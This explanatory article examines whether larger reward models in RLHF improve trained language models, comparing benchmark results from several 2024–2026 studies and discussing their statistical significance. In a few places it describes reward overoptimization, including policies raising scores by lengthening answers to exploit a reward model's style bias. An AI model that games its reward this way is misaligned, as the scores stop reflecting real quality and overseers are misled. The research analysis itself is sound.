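# Reward model size in RLHF: why larger reward models improve some abilities and leave others unchanged

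## How a reward model trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer, using a second model, the reward model, to score its answers. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) switched to a reward model about five times larger. The language model they trained with it gained five points on a test of grade-school mathematics, but most of its other scores changed little.

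RLHF suits goals that people recognise easily but struggle to specify, such as a helpful tone or a good summary. Lambert's book-length introduction, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes three kinds of training that now follow pretraining. Instruction fine-tuning uses examples to teach a model the question-and-answer format. Preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF, adjusts style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capabilities. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks whose answers a program can check. By this account, a better reward model should improve tone and helpfulness before it improves arithmetic, but Ivison and colleagues measured nearly the opposite.

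### From rankings to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for much of the later work. A team at OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3, a pretrained model that continued text fluently but often failed to do what the user asked. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers to produce a supervised starting model.

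For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 preference pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs, minus any ties. Each pair consisted of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one, and the reward model learned to reproduce these labels. In the last step, the policy, which is the language model in training, answered about 31,000 prompts. These prompts had no human labels, so human opinion reached the policy in this step only through the reward model. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the scores.

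The labels in RLHF do not have to come from people. Ivison and colleagues got their best results with UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs that GPT-4 judged.

### What the reward model learns

The usual reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced. Where the original layer gave probabilities for the next word, the new one gives a single number, the reward r. Training minimises the following loss over the preference pairs:

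loss = −log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The reward model is trained with the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which treats the gap between two scores as the log-odds that a labeller prefers the first answer. If the preferred answer scores 2.5 and the rejected one 1.5, the gap is 1, the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. If the preferred answer scored 3 points higher than the rejected one, the probability would be 0.95 and the loss 0.05, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little influence on training.

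The reward model's loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point separately, by shifting the scores until the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The loss also doesn't depend on why the model ranks answers correctly. If the preferred answers in the data are usually longer, a reward model can lower its loss by giving longer answers higher scores.

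Some reward models are trained on more than preferences. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained theirs on preference pairs and on mathematics and programming answers labeled correct or incorrect. These labels train the model directly on correctness, which matters when comparing its effect on mathematics with that of a reward model trained only on preferences.

All of these are scalar reward models, which read an answer once and return a number. For an answer of a given length, the main way to use more computation on the judgement is to enlarge the model. A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary output and writes its verdict as text, with or without reasoning first, so it can also use more computation by reasoning at greater length. Lambert treats generative reward modelling as another name for using a language model as a judge.

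### What the policy maximises

Raising the reward without limit would pull the policy far from the text on which the reward model learned to judge. The standard objective therefore subtracts a cost for moving:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer written by the policy π, and π₀ the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the weight of the KL penalty. Ivison and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their default runs. With this value, the penalty subtracts 0.05 × log 20, or about 0.15, from the reward for an answer that is 20 times more probable under the policy than under the starting model. The penalty is meant to limit overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

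Reward model scores have no natural unit, so the same penalty coefficient β can have different effects under different reward models. The more widely a reward model spreads its scores, the weaker the penalty is relative to the reward. A fair comparison of two reward models may therefore need a different β for each.

### The algorithms

InstructGPT was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes a new answer and the reward model scores it, while a value model estimates from each partial answer how much reward to expect. PPO makes words more probable when the reward is higher than estimated and less probable when it is lower. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, added a clip that removes the incentive to push a word's probability further in the same direction once an update has changed it by more than a set fraction, commonly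 20 per cent.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), described in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024), does not use a value model. Instead, the policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and their average reward replaces the value model's estimate. The common form of GRPO then divides each answer's deviation from the average by the group's standard deviation. For example, four answers with rewards 3, 1, 1 and −1 have an average of 1, so the best receives a weight of +1.41, the worst −1.41 and the middle two 0. If all four rewards had been equal, the prompt would have given no signal. The reward can come from an answer checker instead of a learned model. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on mathematics with software tools, uses a rule-based check of the result and omits the KL penalty.

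Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes out: the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Turned round, this expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities,

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

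Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss cancels the last term, because both answers in a preference pair share the prompt. The result is a loss on the policy itself. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains on preference pairs directly, without reinforcement learning. Ordinary DPO uses pairs fixed in advance, so there is no reward model size to vary unless a reward model labelled the pairs.

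Online DPO reintroduces a reward model, or another judge, into training. The current policy generates two or more answers, the judge picks a better and a worse one, and the policy takes a DPO step on that pair. The step uses only which answer was preferred, so the size of the score gap has no effect beyond the choice of pair.

Best-of-N samples N answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, without training the policy further. Ivison and colleagues used it with N = 16 to compare reward models on identical sets of answers, so that only the scoring differed.

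### What the benchmarks measure

| Benchmark | Content | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | A program compares the final number with the known answer |
| MATH | Harder problems from school mathematics competitions | A program compares the final answer with a reference |
| AIME | The American Invitational Mathematics Examination: 15 difficult problems, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999 | A program compares the number with the known answer |
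| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects | A program checks the chosen option |
| AlpacaEval | Open-ended instructions | A language model, usually GPT-4, picks between the policy's answer and a reference model's; version 2 can correct for length |
| ArenaHard | Difficult requests from users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots | A language model compares the policy's answer with a baseline model's |
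| RewardBench | Pairs of answers on chat, safety and reasoning (mostly code) | A program checks whether the reward model scores the labelled better answer higher |

RewardBench tests the reward model and involves no policy. The other six benchmarks test the policy, and preference training can be expected to change scores on some of them more than others. MMLU mainly tests knowledge. When Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 different preference data sets, the resulting models' MMLU scores were all within about a point of one another, so a flat MMLU score is weak evidence against a larger reward model. In the same experiments, GPT-4 both labelled the preference pairs and graded AlpacaEval, so part of any gain on AlpacaEval may only reflect a closer match to GPT-4's preferences.

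### Four links from size to score

An enlarged reward model can raise a benchmark score only if four things happen in turn, and improvement can leak away at each.

For a larger reward model to improve a benchmark score, it first has to order more answers correctly. This better judgement then has to produce a better training signal on the policy's own answers, which may look unlike those in the preference pairs. They may also be very similar to each other, and the ability to tell a good essay from a poor one is of little use when all the policy's essays are about equally good. The signal then has to change the policy's behaviour within the limits set by the KL penalty. It can only reinforce correct solutions that the policy already produces occasionally, because a solution that never appears among the samples can't be rewarded. Finally, the benchmark has to measure the change. GSM8K scores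 only the final answer, so a clearer explanation of the same sum doesn't raise the score.

The available tests cover different parts of this chain. RewardBench tests whether a larger reward model judges answers better. Best-of-N covers more of the chain because it applies the reward model to the policy's own answers, but only to those the policy gives before training. A GSM8K score after PPO depends on every step, so if it fails to rise, the score alone does not show at which step the gain was lost.

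### Why InstructGPT used a small reward model

Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model to train all of them. The largest policy was about 29 times as large as the reward model.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size and gave its reasons in an appendix. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out pairs, but its training was less stable, which made its weights less suitable for initialising PPO's value model. A reward model and value model of that size would also have greatly increased the computation that PPO required. The 6-billion-parameter version trained stably across a wide range of learning rates and, in preliminary experiments, "led to equally strong PPO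 models". Using one reward model throughout also made it easier to see the effect of policy size.

Much of this reflects how models were trained in 2022. GRPO has no value model to initialise, so that objection no longer applies. A larger reward model still needs more computation, but this may affect training time less than memory. Ivison and colleagues found that writing the answers took more than 95 per cent of PPO training time, and a scalar reward model only has to read them. The remark about equally strong policies is the most relevant to reward model size, but Ouyang and colleagues made it in a single sentence without figures. Ivison and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their own result, and say that to their knowledge they were the first to vary reward model size and report how the trained policies scored.

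## Two broad tests of enlarging only the reward model

Two studies from 2024 kept the policy the same, enlarged the reward model and scored the trained policies on a range of benchmarks. Ivison and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington, published their study in June. Hou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, published theirs in December. Both teams found the most consistent gains in mathematics and other reasoning, though each also found exceptions. Newer models have since replaced all the models they trained, so the differences between the scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

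### Four reward models for one policy

Ivison and colleagues' main experiments used Tülu 2 13B as the policy. This is a 13-billion-parameter (13B) version of Meta's Llama 2 that Ai2 had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The reward models also started from Tülu 2, at 13B and 70B. The team trained a reward model of each size on UltraFeedback's 60,908 preference pairs, and another of each size on a mixture of 259,851 pairs. The mixture combined UltraFeedback with five other sources, including votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. It also included 6,949 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems.

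The team then ran PPO once with each reward model, starting from the same policy and using the UltraFeedback prompts each time. Each run made one pass through the prompts, and the policy generated one answer per prompt.

Eleven benchmarks covered six categories:

- factual knowledge: MMLU
- reasoning: GSM8K and Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles in logic and language
- coding: HumanEval+ and MBPP+
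- truthfulness: TruthfulQA
- safety: ToxiGen and XSTest
- instruction following: AlpacaEval 1 and 2, and IFEval, which checks explicit constraints such as a minimum length

The overall average gives each category the same weight, however many benchmarks it contains.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
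| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

Before PPO, the policy scored 46.0 on GSM8K, 5.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and 56.8 overall. PPO with the smaller UltraFeedback reward model raised the overall average by 5.4 points, and switching to the 70B version added another 0.6. The switch raised the GSM8K score from 53.0 to 58.0 but hardly changed the AlpacaEval 2 score. This comparison underlies the paper's main finding that larger reward models mostly help mathematics.

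The results differed for the two reward models trained on the mixture. The larger one raised GSM8K only from 51.0 to 51.5, but raised AlpacaEval 2 from 25.7 to 31.6. Taken alone, these two rows would suggest that a larger reward model helps with chat but not with mathematics.

Direct tests of the reward models do not predict training results very well either. The 13B reward model trained on the mixture had the highest RewardBench score of the four, but PPO with it produced the policy with the lowest overall average.

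### Which categories improved

Ivison and colleagues also published scores by category for the UltraFeedback comparison. They repeated the comparison with 8B and 70B reward models and a policy based on Llama 3 8B, a newer Meta model.

| Category | Llama 2 13B policy: 13B → 70B reward model | Change | Llama 3 8B policy: 8B → 70B reward model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 56.0 → 55.4 | −0.6 | 59.5 → 58.5 | −1.0 |
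| Reasoning | 52.0 → 53.9 | +1.9 | 57.0 → 60.8 | +3.8 |
| Coding | 47.7 → 47.3 | −0.4 | 55.9 → 55.0 | −0.9 |
| Truthfulness | 71.5 → 72.3 | +0.8 | 69.6 → 72.8 | +3.2 |
| Safety | 91.8 → 91.9 | +0.1 | 91.4 → 91.8 | +0.4 |
| Instruction following | 54.4 → 55.8 | +1.4 | 56.0 → 55.8 | −0.2 |
| Overall average | 62.2 → 62.8 | +0.6 | 64.9 → 65.8 | +0.9 |

The Llama 2 policy's scores in the six categories rose by a net total of 3.2 points, which raised its average by 0.53 before rounding. Reasoning added 0.32 to the average, instruction following 0.23 and truthfulness 0.13, while coding and factual knowledge together lowered it by 0.17.

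The reasoning score is the mean of GSM8K and Big-Bench Hard. Since GSM8K rose by 5 points and the mean by only 1.9, the Big-Bench Hard score must have fallen by about 1.2 points, from 51.0 to 49.8, which is close to the policy's score before PPO. The larger reward model improved grade-school arithmetic in this experiment, but there is no sign that it improved reasoning in general. The GSM8K gain added 0.42 to the overall average, and the gains and losses on the other ten benchmarks nearly cancelled out.

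The Llama 3 repeat again shows a gain in reasoning, but truthfulness rose almost as much. The policy scored 58.6 on reasoning before PPO. Training with the 8B reward model lowered that score by 1.6 points and training with the 70B one raised it by 2.2, so 1.6 points of the larger reward model's 3.8-point advantage came from avoiding a decline. This advantage would not have been expected from RewardBench, since the *Model Card for Llama 3 Tulu V2 70B RM* lists a score of 71.0 for the 70B reward model and 73.6 for the 8B one.

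Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's co-authors, wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* (2024), a newsletter post, that the bigger reward model "increased some benchmarks but not others, and not reliably". He added that the team had so far been less successful with PPO on other base models than on Llama 2. The paper still recommends a large reward model, but adds in a footnote that anyone short of computing power can use the 13B one, which performs almost as well.

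### Training on the right prompts

Ivison and colleagues also tested whether a larger reward model makes better use of prompts chosen for a purpose. They trained policies on three sets of prompts: questions from the GSM8K training set, mathematics prompts picked from UltraFeedback and from two logs of real conversations, and 20,000 random UltraFeedback prompts.

Both 70B reward models produced large improvements on the GSM8K test when PPO used the GSM8K training questions. The best policy reached 62 per cent, up from 46 before PPO. PPO did not use the known answers to these questions, so the whole training signal came from the reward model's scores. Under the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, by contrast, policies did worse with any prompts other than UltraFeedback's. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the small reward model judged unfamiliar prompts poorly.

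The 16-point gain is the difference between the best trained policy and an untrained one, so it reflects the combined effect of PPO, the matched prompts and the reward model, not the effect of reward model size alone.

The team next tried to get the same benefit without giving up general ability. They added 20,000 mathematics prompts and 20,000 coding prompts to UltraFeedback, then randomly sampled 60,908 prompts from the combined set to keep the amount of training the same. This did not work. With the 70B UltraFeedback reward model, GSM8K fell from 58.0 to 56.5 and the overall average from 62.8 to 62.4, although coding rose by about a point.

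The Llama 3 policy did much worse with the mixed prompts. Reasoning fell from 60.8 to 40.6, coding from 55.0 to 48.2, and the overall average from 65.8 to 58.9, which is lower than before PPO. Using a 70B reward model evidently did not prevent this decline. The paper reports only that mixed prompts did not improve performance and does not explain why the scores fell so far.

### How much the GSM8K gain can prove

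The significance of a 5-point gain depends on how many questions the policies answered. Ivison and colleagues report thirteen GSM8K scores to one decimal place (one for the starting policy, eight for policies after PPO and four for best-of-16), and all of them end in .0 or .5. If the policies had answered all 1,319 questions in the full test set, each score would have had about a one in five chance of ending that way, and the odds against all thirteen doing so would have been more than a billion to one.

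A sample of 200 questions would produce these half-point steps, and an earlier version of the same evaluation suite did use 200 randomly chosen GSM8K questions to save time. The figure of 200 is still an inference, though a fairly safe one, because the paper's appendix D mentions only "the test set of GSM" and *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the paper on Tülu 2, gives no number.

On 200 questions, scores of 53.0 and 58.0 per cent mean 106 and 116 correct answers. The standard error of a score p on n questions is

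√( p(1 − p) / n )

which comes to 3.5 points for each of the two scores. If the scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be 5.0 points, the same size as the gain. A gap at least this wide would then appear by chance about three times in ten.

This is somewhat too harsh, because both policies presumably answered the same 200 questions. A paired test looks only at the questions that one policy got right and the other got wrong. A net gain of ten questions is significant at the usual 5 per cent level if there are at most 20 such questions (a split of 15 to 5). If there are 30, split 20 to 10, the p-value is 0.10. The paper gives only the totals, so readers can't tell which case applies.

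The 5-point gain is also the largest of several. Counting the runs with mixed prompts, Ivison and colleagues made four comparisons in which only the size of the reward model was meant to differ:

| Data for the reward model | Prompts for PPO | GSM8K with 13B | GSM8K with 70B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 53.0 | 58.0 | +5.0 |
| UltraFeedback | Mixed | 54.5 | 56.5 | +2.0 |
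| Mixture | UltraFeedback | 51.0 | 51.5 | +0.5 |
| Mixture | Mixed | 50.5 | 52.0 | +1.5 |

The average gain is 2.25 points, less than half the headline figure. Picking out the largest of several differences makes chance results look convincing. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) gives an example from a re-test of GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of GSM8K problems rewritten with new names and numbers. The small model Gemma 2B scored 7 points lower on the rewritten problems, with a p-value of 0.03, which rose to 0.44 after correction for the number of tests.

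All four gains are positive, which is some evidence, but weaker evidence than four separate experiments would provide, because the policies answered the same questions and the team trained only two reward models of each size.

The rise in AlpacaEval 2 from 25.7 to 31.6 is the more reliable result. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the standard error of the difference is roughly 2.2 points, and the gain is more than two and a half times that. But like the other result, it is the largest of several differences, and it depends on the kinds of answers GPT-4 favors.

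None of these calculations includes the variation between training runs, but two averages in the paper suggest how large it might be. The main results give an overall average of 62.2 for PPO with the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, while an appendix gives 61.7 for what the paper describes as the same set-up. This difference of 0.5 is nearly as large as the 0.6 gain from the 70B reward model.

### What else changed with the reward model

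The comparison also changed the size of PPO's value model, because Ivison and colleagues started it as a copy of the reward model. Ai2 lists the value model at 68.7 billion parameters for the 70B UltraFeedback run and 12.9 billion for the matching 13B run. A larger and more accurate value model could help the policy even if the reward model's scores were no better.

The runs with 70B reward models also used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.0325 instead of 0.05, because the larger reward models had worked better with a weaker penalty in pilot experiments. This is a reasonable way to give each reward model a fair chance, but the weaker penalty meant the policy could move further from its starting point, and some of the gain may come from that.

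The study by Hou and colleagues helps with the first of these problems because it used GRPO, which has no value model, as well as PPO to train policies.

### The same test with a 32B reward model

Hou and colleagues used the openly released GLM4-9B as the policy and compared reward models of 9B and 32B. They trained both reward models on the same data, about 40 per cent open-ended chat, 30 per cent mathematics and 30 per cent code. The policy wrote several answers to each prompt, and the team rescaled the rewards within each group of answers in both the PPO and GRPO runs. This makes it less likely that a reward model had more influence merely because its scores were more spread out.

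The benchmarks included MATH, GSM8K, MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). Each cell below gives the score with the 9B reward model, then with the 32B one.

| Training | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| PPO, 4 answers per prompt | 51.4 → 53.5 | 30.1 → 32.6 | 24.0 → 24.3 | 85.0 → 86.5 | 71.0 → 70.4 | 52.3 → 53.5 |
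| GRPO, 4 answers | 51.5 → 52.8 | 31.1 → 32.3 | 21.0 → 24.3 | 86.1 → 86.9 | 70.3 → 72.0 | 52.0 → 53.6 |
| PPO, 16 answers | 52.8 → 53.3 | 31.5 → 33.0 | 24.3 → 25.0 | 85.5 → 87.2 | 71.1 → 69.4 | 53.0 → 53.6 |
| GRPO, 16 answers | 52.6 → 52.7 | 31.7 → 33.9 | 22.8 → 24.5 | 86.1 → 87.0 | 72.2 → 71.4 | 53.1 → 53.9 |

The 32B reward model gave better results in all sixteen comparisons on the four benchmarks other than MMLU. The gains are small, from 0.1 to 3.3 points. They average 1.9 points on GPQA, 1.5 on LiveCodeBench, 1.2 on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH, so science and programming benefited slightly more than mathematics. The gains are about as large with GRPO as with PPO, which suggests that a larger reward model can help through its scores alone, without a larger value model.

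Most of the individual gains are too small to be strong evidence. If the team used the full GSM8K test set, each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so a gain of 1.5 points could easily be chance. The consistency across benchmarks and algorithms is better evidence, but all sixteen comparisons involve the same two reward models. If this 32B reward model happened to be unusually good for its size, it would raise the larger model's results in every comparison.

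The larger reward model had a consistent advantage in reasoning only when the policy wrote more than two answers to each prompt. Ivison and colleagues had their policy write one, which may partly explain why their gains varied so much. Going from 4 answers to 16 also narrowed the gap in average score between the reward models, from 1.2 points to 0.6 with PPO. Hou and colleagues consider both a larger reward model and more answers worth the extra compute, and recommend 4 or 8 answers per prompt.

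### Chat, knowledge and noisy labels

Outside reasoning, the larger reward model did not help reliably. MMLU scores fell in three of the four comparisons and rose in one. Hou and colleagues call the losses an alignment tax, the usual term for general ability lost in preference training. On AlignBench, a Chinese-language test of open-ended answers, policies trained with the smaller reward model did clearly better. The team left out the benchmark's mathematics and Chinese reasoning questions to measure only general preferences.

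Their explanation is that a larger reward model tends to fit the noise in preference data. They did not test this, but Ivison and colleagues reached a similar idea from different evidence. With UltraFeedback data, their 70B reward model beat the 13B one on every part of RewardBench, for example by 74.8 to 65.0 on reasoning. With the mixture, it lost on every part, for example by 65.9 to 78.1 on reasoning. Since the reasoning pairs are mostly code, Ivison and colleagues suspect that the Stack Exchange votes are the cause. These votes are a rough guide to answer quality, and a 70B model has more capacity to learn their quirks.

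Results from the same 70B reward model weaken the argument. It was better than its 13B counterpart at picking answers in best-of-16, and PPO with it gave the large rise in AlpacaEval 2. Neither result would be expected if noisy preferences had spoiled its judgement of chat. Later studies did find gains in chat from larger reward models.

The labels differed too. Hou and colleagues trained their reward models on correctness labels for mathematics and code, and used preference pairs only for chat. A correctness label has a definite meaning, and a larger model may gain more from clean labels than from noisy ones. Their results alone are not enough to separate the effect of the task from that of the label.

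Ivison and colleagues' UltraFeedback reward models learned only from preferences, yet GSM8K still showed the largest gain from the larger model. If that gain is real, a larger reward model can help with mathematics without correctness labels. Correctness labels were also not sufficient for a clear gain in this study. The mixture contained nearly 7,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, although these made up less than 3 per cent of it, and the GSM8K gain with the mixture was close to zero.

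### Better selection than training

Both teams also tested their reward models with best-of-N. In each case, using the larger reward model to select answers improved results much more than using its scores to train a policy with PPO.

In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, choosing among 16 answers from the policy before PPO with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model gave a GSM8K score of 67.0, and the policy trained with PPO on the same reward model scored 58.0. For the 70B reward model trained on the mixture, the scores were 67.5 and 51.5. The two reward models were about equally good at picking out correct solutions, but the trained policies differed by 6.5 points. Something other than an inability to recognise correct solutions therefore caused the second policy's low score.

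The loss is clearer on Big-Bench Hard. In best-of-16, the larger UltraFeedback reward model scored 59.9 and the smaller one 50.0. After PPO, by the calculation above, the policy trained with the larger reward model scored about a point lower than the one trained with the smaller.

Some shortfall is expected, since best-of-16 gets sixteen attempts at each test question and the trained policy gets one. But this does not explain why a reward model that is better at selecting answers would fail to train a better policy.

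Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in the average score on MATH, GPQA, LiveCodeBench and GSM8K, where the gains from PPO were much smaller than those from best-of-N. They also tested whether longer training, with more than 200,000 prompts, would close the gap. The reward rose steadily throughout, but scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench rose quickly at first and then almost stopped improving. They attribute this to either errors in the reward model or the training algorithm, but their experiments do not show which.

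### Larger policies gained less

Both studies described so far trained policies of 8B to 13B, usually with larger reward models. Hou and colleagues also tested larger policies, of up to 200B. With a 32B reward model, the average gain on MATH, LiveCodeBench and GPQA fell from 4.4 points for the 9B policy to 1.9 for the 200B one.

Hou and colleagues report the same decline with a 200B reward model, which weakens the explanation that a policy needs a reward model of at least its own size because a weaker model cannot detect improvements in a stronger one's output. A simpler possibility is that a larger policy makes fewer mistakes to begin with and has less room to improve. The same gain in points would then remove a larger share of its errors. They report the gains only in points, so the figures leave both explanations open.

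Ai2's own study does not seem to have led it to adopt large reward models. Its next set of models, *Tulu 3*, came out in November 2024. The release lists a single 8B reward model for the 8B, 70B and 405B policies, and the last stage of their training used verifiable rewards.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

Hou and colleagues also tested whether more detailed labels improve a reward model. The reward models described above were outcome reward models, trained to judge a finished answer. A process reward model also learns to judge each step. To label the steps without human help, the team had a language model continue from each step several times and counted how often the continuations reached the correct final answer. If most continuations from a step fail, that step is probably a mistake.

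The process reward models had step labels only for mathematics, and they helped consistently only in that subject. They beat outcome reward models at every size tested when choosing among 64 answers to problems from MATH-500, a 500-question selection from MATH. Results for science and programming were mixed. The 9B process reward model was better than the outcome version on LiveCodeBench and worse on GPQA, and the 32B results were reversed.

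Because of this, the team used outcome reward models rather than step-by-step scores for all their policy training. The advantage in mathematics is thus an advantage in selecting answers, and their comparison of best-of-N with PPO suggests that only part of it would remain after policy training.

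## Where larger reward models helped outside mathematics

Neither of the 2024 studies found a dependable gain from a larger reward model outside mathematics and other reasoning. Several teams have since reported such gains in chat, fiction, programming and questions about images, but they also used newer models and, in most cases, different kinds of labels. In some of these experiments, the reward model's size mattered less than how the team trained it.

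### Chat scores and answer length

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) compared reward models with 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B parameters. All four started from Qwen2.5-Instruct models and were trained on the same 82,000 preference pairs. Human annotators had judged about 46,000 of these. For the rest, the team paired good answers from a weaker language model with bad answers from a stronger one. To get the bad answers, the team prompted the stronger model with a slightly off-topic version of the question. A reward model can't rank these pairs correctly just by recognising the stronger model's style.

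The starting policy was AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, which Nvidia had already trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and then on code. The team trained it separately with each reward model, using GRPO with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty.

The 72B reward model gave the best chat score on ArenaHard with style control, which corrects for features such as length. It also scored about 3 points higher than the 7B model on AIME 2025, but their code scores differed by less than 1 point. Wang and colleagues published the scores for each size only as a graph, so the exact gain on ArenaHard is not available.

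Training with the 7B reward model tended to raise scores by making the policy's answers longer, and the policy's ArenaHard score was much lower with style control than without it. With the 72B reward model, answer length stayed far more stable. Wang and colleagues had seen a similar difference when they trained the reward models. The smaller models' scores depended more on an answer's style and less on its overall quality. However, the four sizes had similar RewardBench scores of 92.0, 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2.

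Training with the 7B reward model was also prone to collapse. The team tried three versions of the recipe to prevent this, each with a weak KL penalty. The table shows each run's best checkpoint before collapse.

| Recipe with the 7B reward model | Step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style control | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averaged over all tokens | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Loss averaged within each answer first | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
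| The same, with rewards squeezed into the range −1 to 1 | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

The last version trained stably for the longest time and had the highest plain ArenaHard score. But its style-controlled score was 0.8 points below the second version's, so the extra training seems to have mainly improved the style of the answers.

The 3-point gain on AIME 2025 is small. In these runs, changing the recipe moved that score by 2 points with the same reward model. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 3 points is about one more problem solved.

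The comparison of sizes probably favoured the 72B reward model, because all four sizes used the same recipe. The stabilising changes, which the 7B reward model needed, did not help when the team trained a different 8B policy with the 72B reward model. That policy scored 90.0 on ArenaHard with the changes and 91.0 without them. Using settings suited to each reward model might therefore have narrowed the gap.

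The gain in mathematics is also odd because the larger reward model did not score solutions to mathematics problems. Nvidia's recipe leaves mathematics and competitive programming out of the RLHF prompts because the team considered a learned reward less reliable there than an answer checker. In early experiments, including mathematics prompts had lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2 points.

After RLHF with a 72B reward model, Nvidia's final models lost between 12 and 21 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit constraints. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to a conflict between the qualities people prefer and strict obedience to the constraints. They recovered the loss in a later training stage that used a program to check the constraints. They suggest that a stronger reward model might avoid the problem, but did not test this.

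### Creative writing

A program can't check whether a story is good, so *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used a trained model, called Gold, as the standard of quality for fiction. Gold is a 32B Qwen3 model fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of human-written stories from Reddit. Both stories in a pair answered the same prompt, and the one with more votes counted as better. On 1,000 other pairs, Gold agreed with the votes 79 per cent of the time.

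Gold then labelled nearly 22,000 more pairs, which the team used to train smaller generative reward models, or judges, of 0.6B to 14B parameters. During online DPO, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt. The judge compared them twice, once in each order, and the team discarded the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps, the team saved a sample of the policy's stories, which Gold later compared with stories from other runs and stages of training.

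These comparisons produce Elo ratings, as in chess. A 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of the time, and a 400-point lead means winning about 91 per cent. The team trained one set of judges to give only a verdict (Answer-Only) and another to reason first (Thinking). The table shows the average of each run's five highest ratings for a 4B policy, with the highest in brackets.

| Judge size | Answer-Only judge | Thinking judge |
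|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1467 (1488) | about 1326 (1353) |
| 8B | 1513 (1549) | 1488 (1507) |
| 14B | 1630 (1719) | 1437 (1451) |

The values for the 4B Thinking judge come from subtracting the gaps that Raychev and colleagues report between the two kinds of judge.

Replacing a 4B Answer-Only judge with a 14B one added 163 points, enough to win about 72 per cent of comparisons. The 14B judge was more than three times the size of the policy it trained, so there was no sign that a judge stops being useful once it is larger than the policy. Thinking judges also improved with size overall, but the 14B one did slightly worse than the 8B one.

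Raychev and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ratings against the logarithm of model size. For Answer-Only judges, each doubling of judge size was associated with about 136 more points, and each doubling of policy size with about 176. Between the 4B and 14B judges, the observed gain was only about 90 points per doubling, which suggests that the gains were steepest among the smallest judges. The fit is based on a small set of runs, with only one for each combination of sizes.

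Enlarging the judge could help almost as much as enlarging the policy. A 4B policy with a 14B Answer-Only judge reached 1630, and an 8B policy with a 4B judge reached 1645. The first combination is attractive when the finished model must be cheap to run, because the judge is only needed during training.

These ratings are less certain evidence of the stories' quality. Gold supplied the labels for the judges and also graded the policies, so a larger judge may have done better simply by imitating Gold more closely. Gold learned from stories written by people, so its 79 per cent agreement with Reddit voters may not carry over to stories that a policy has written to score well with a judge.

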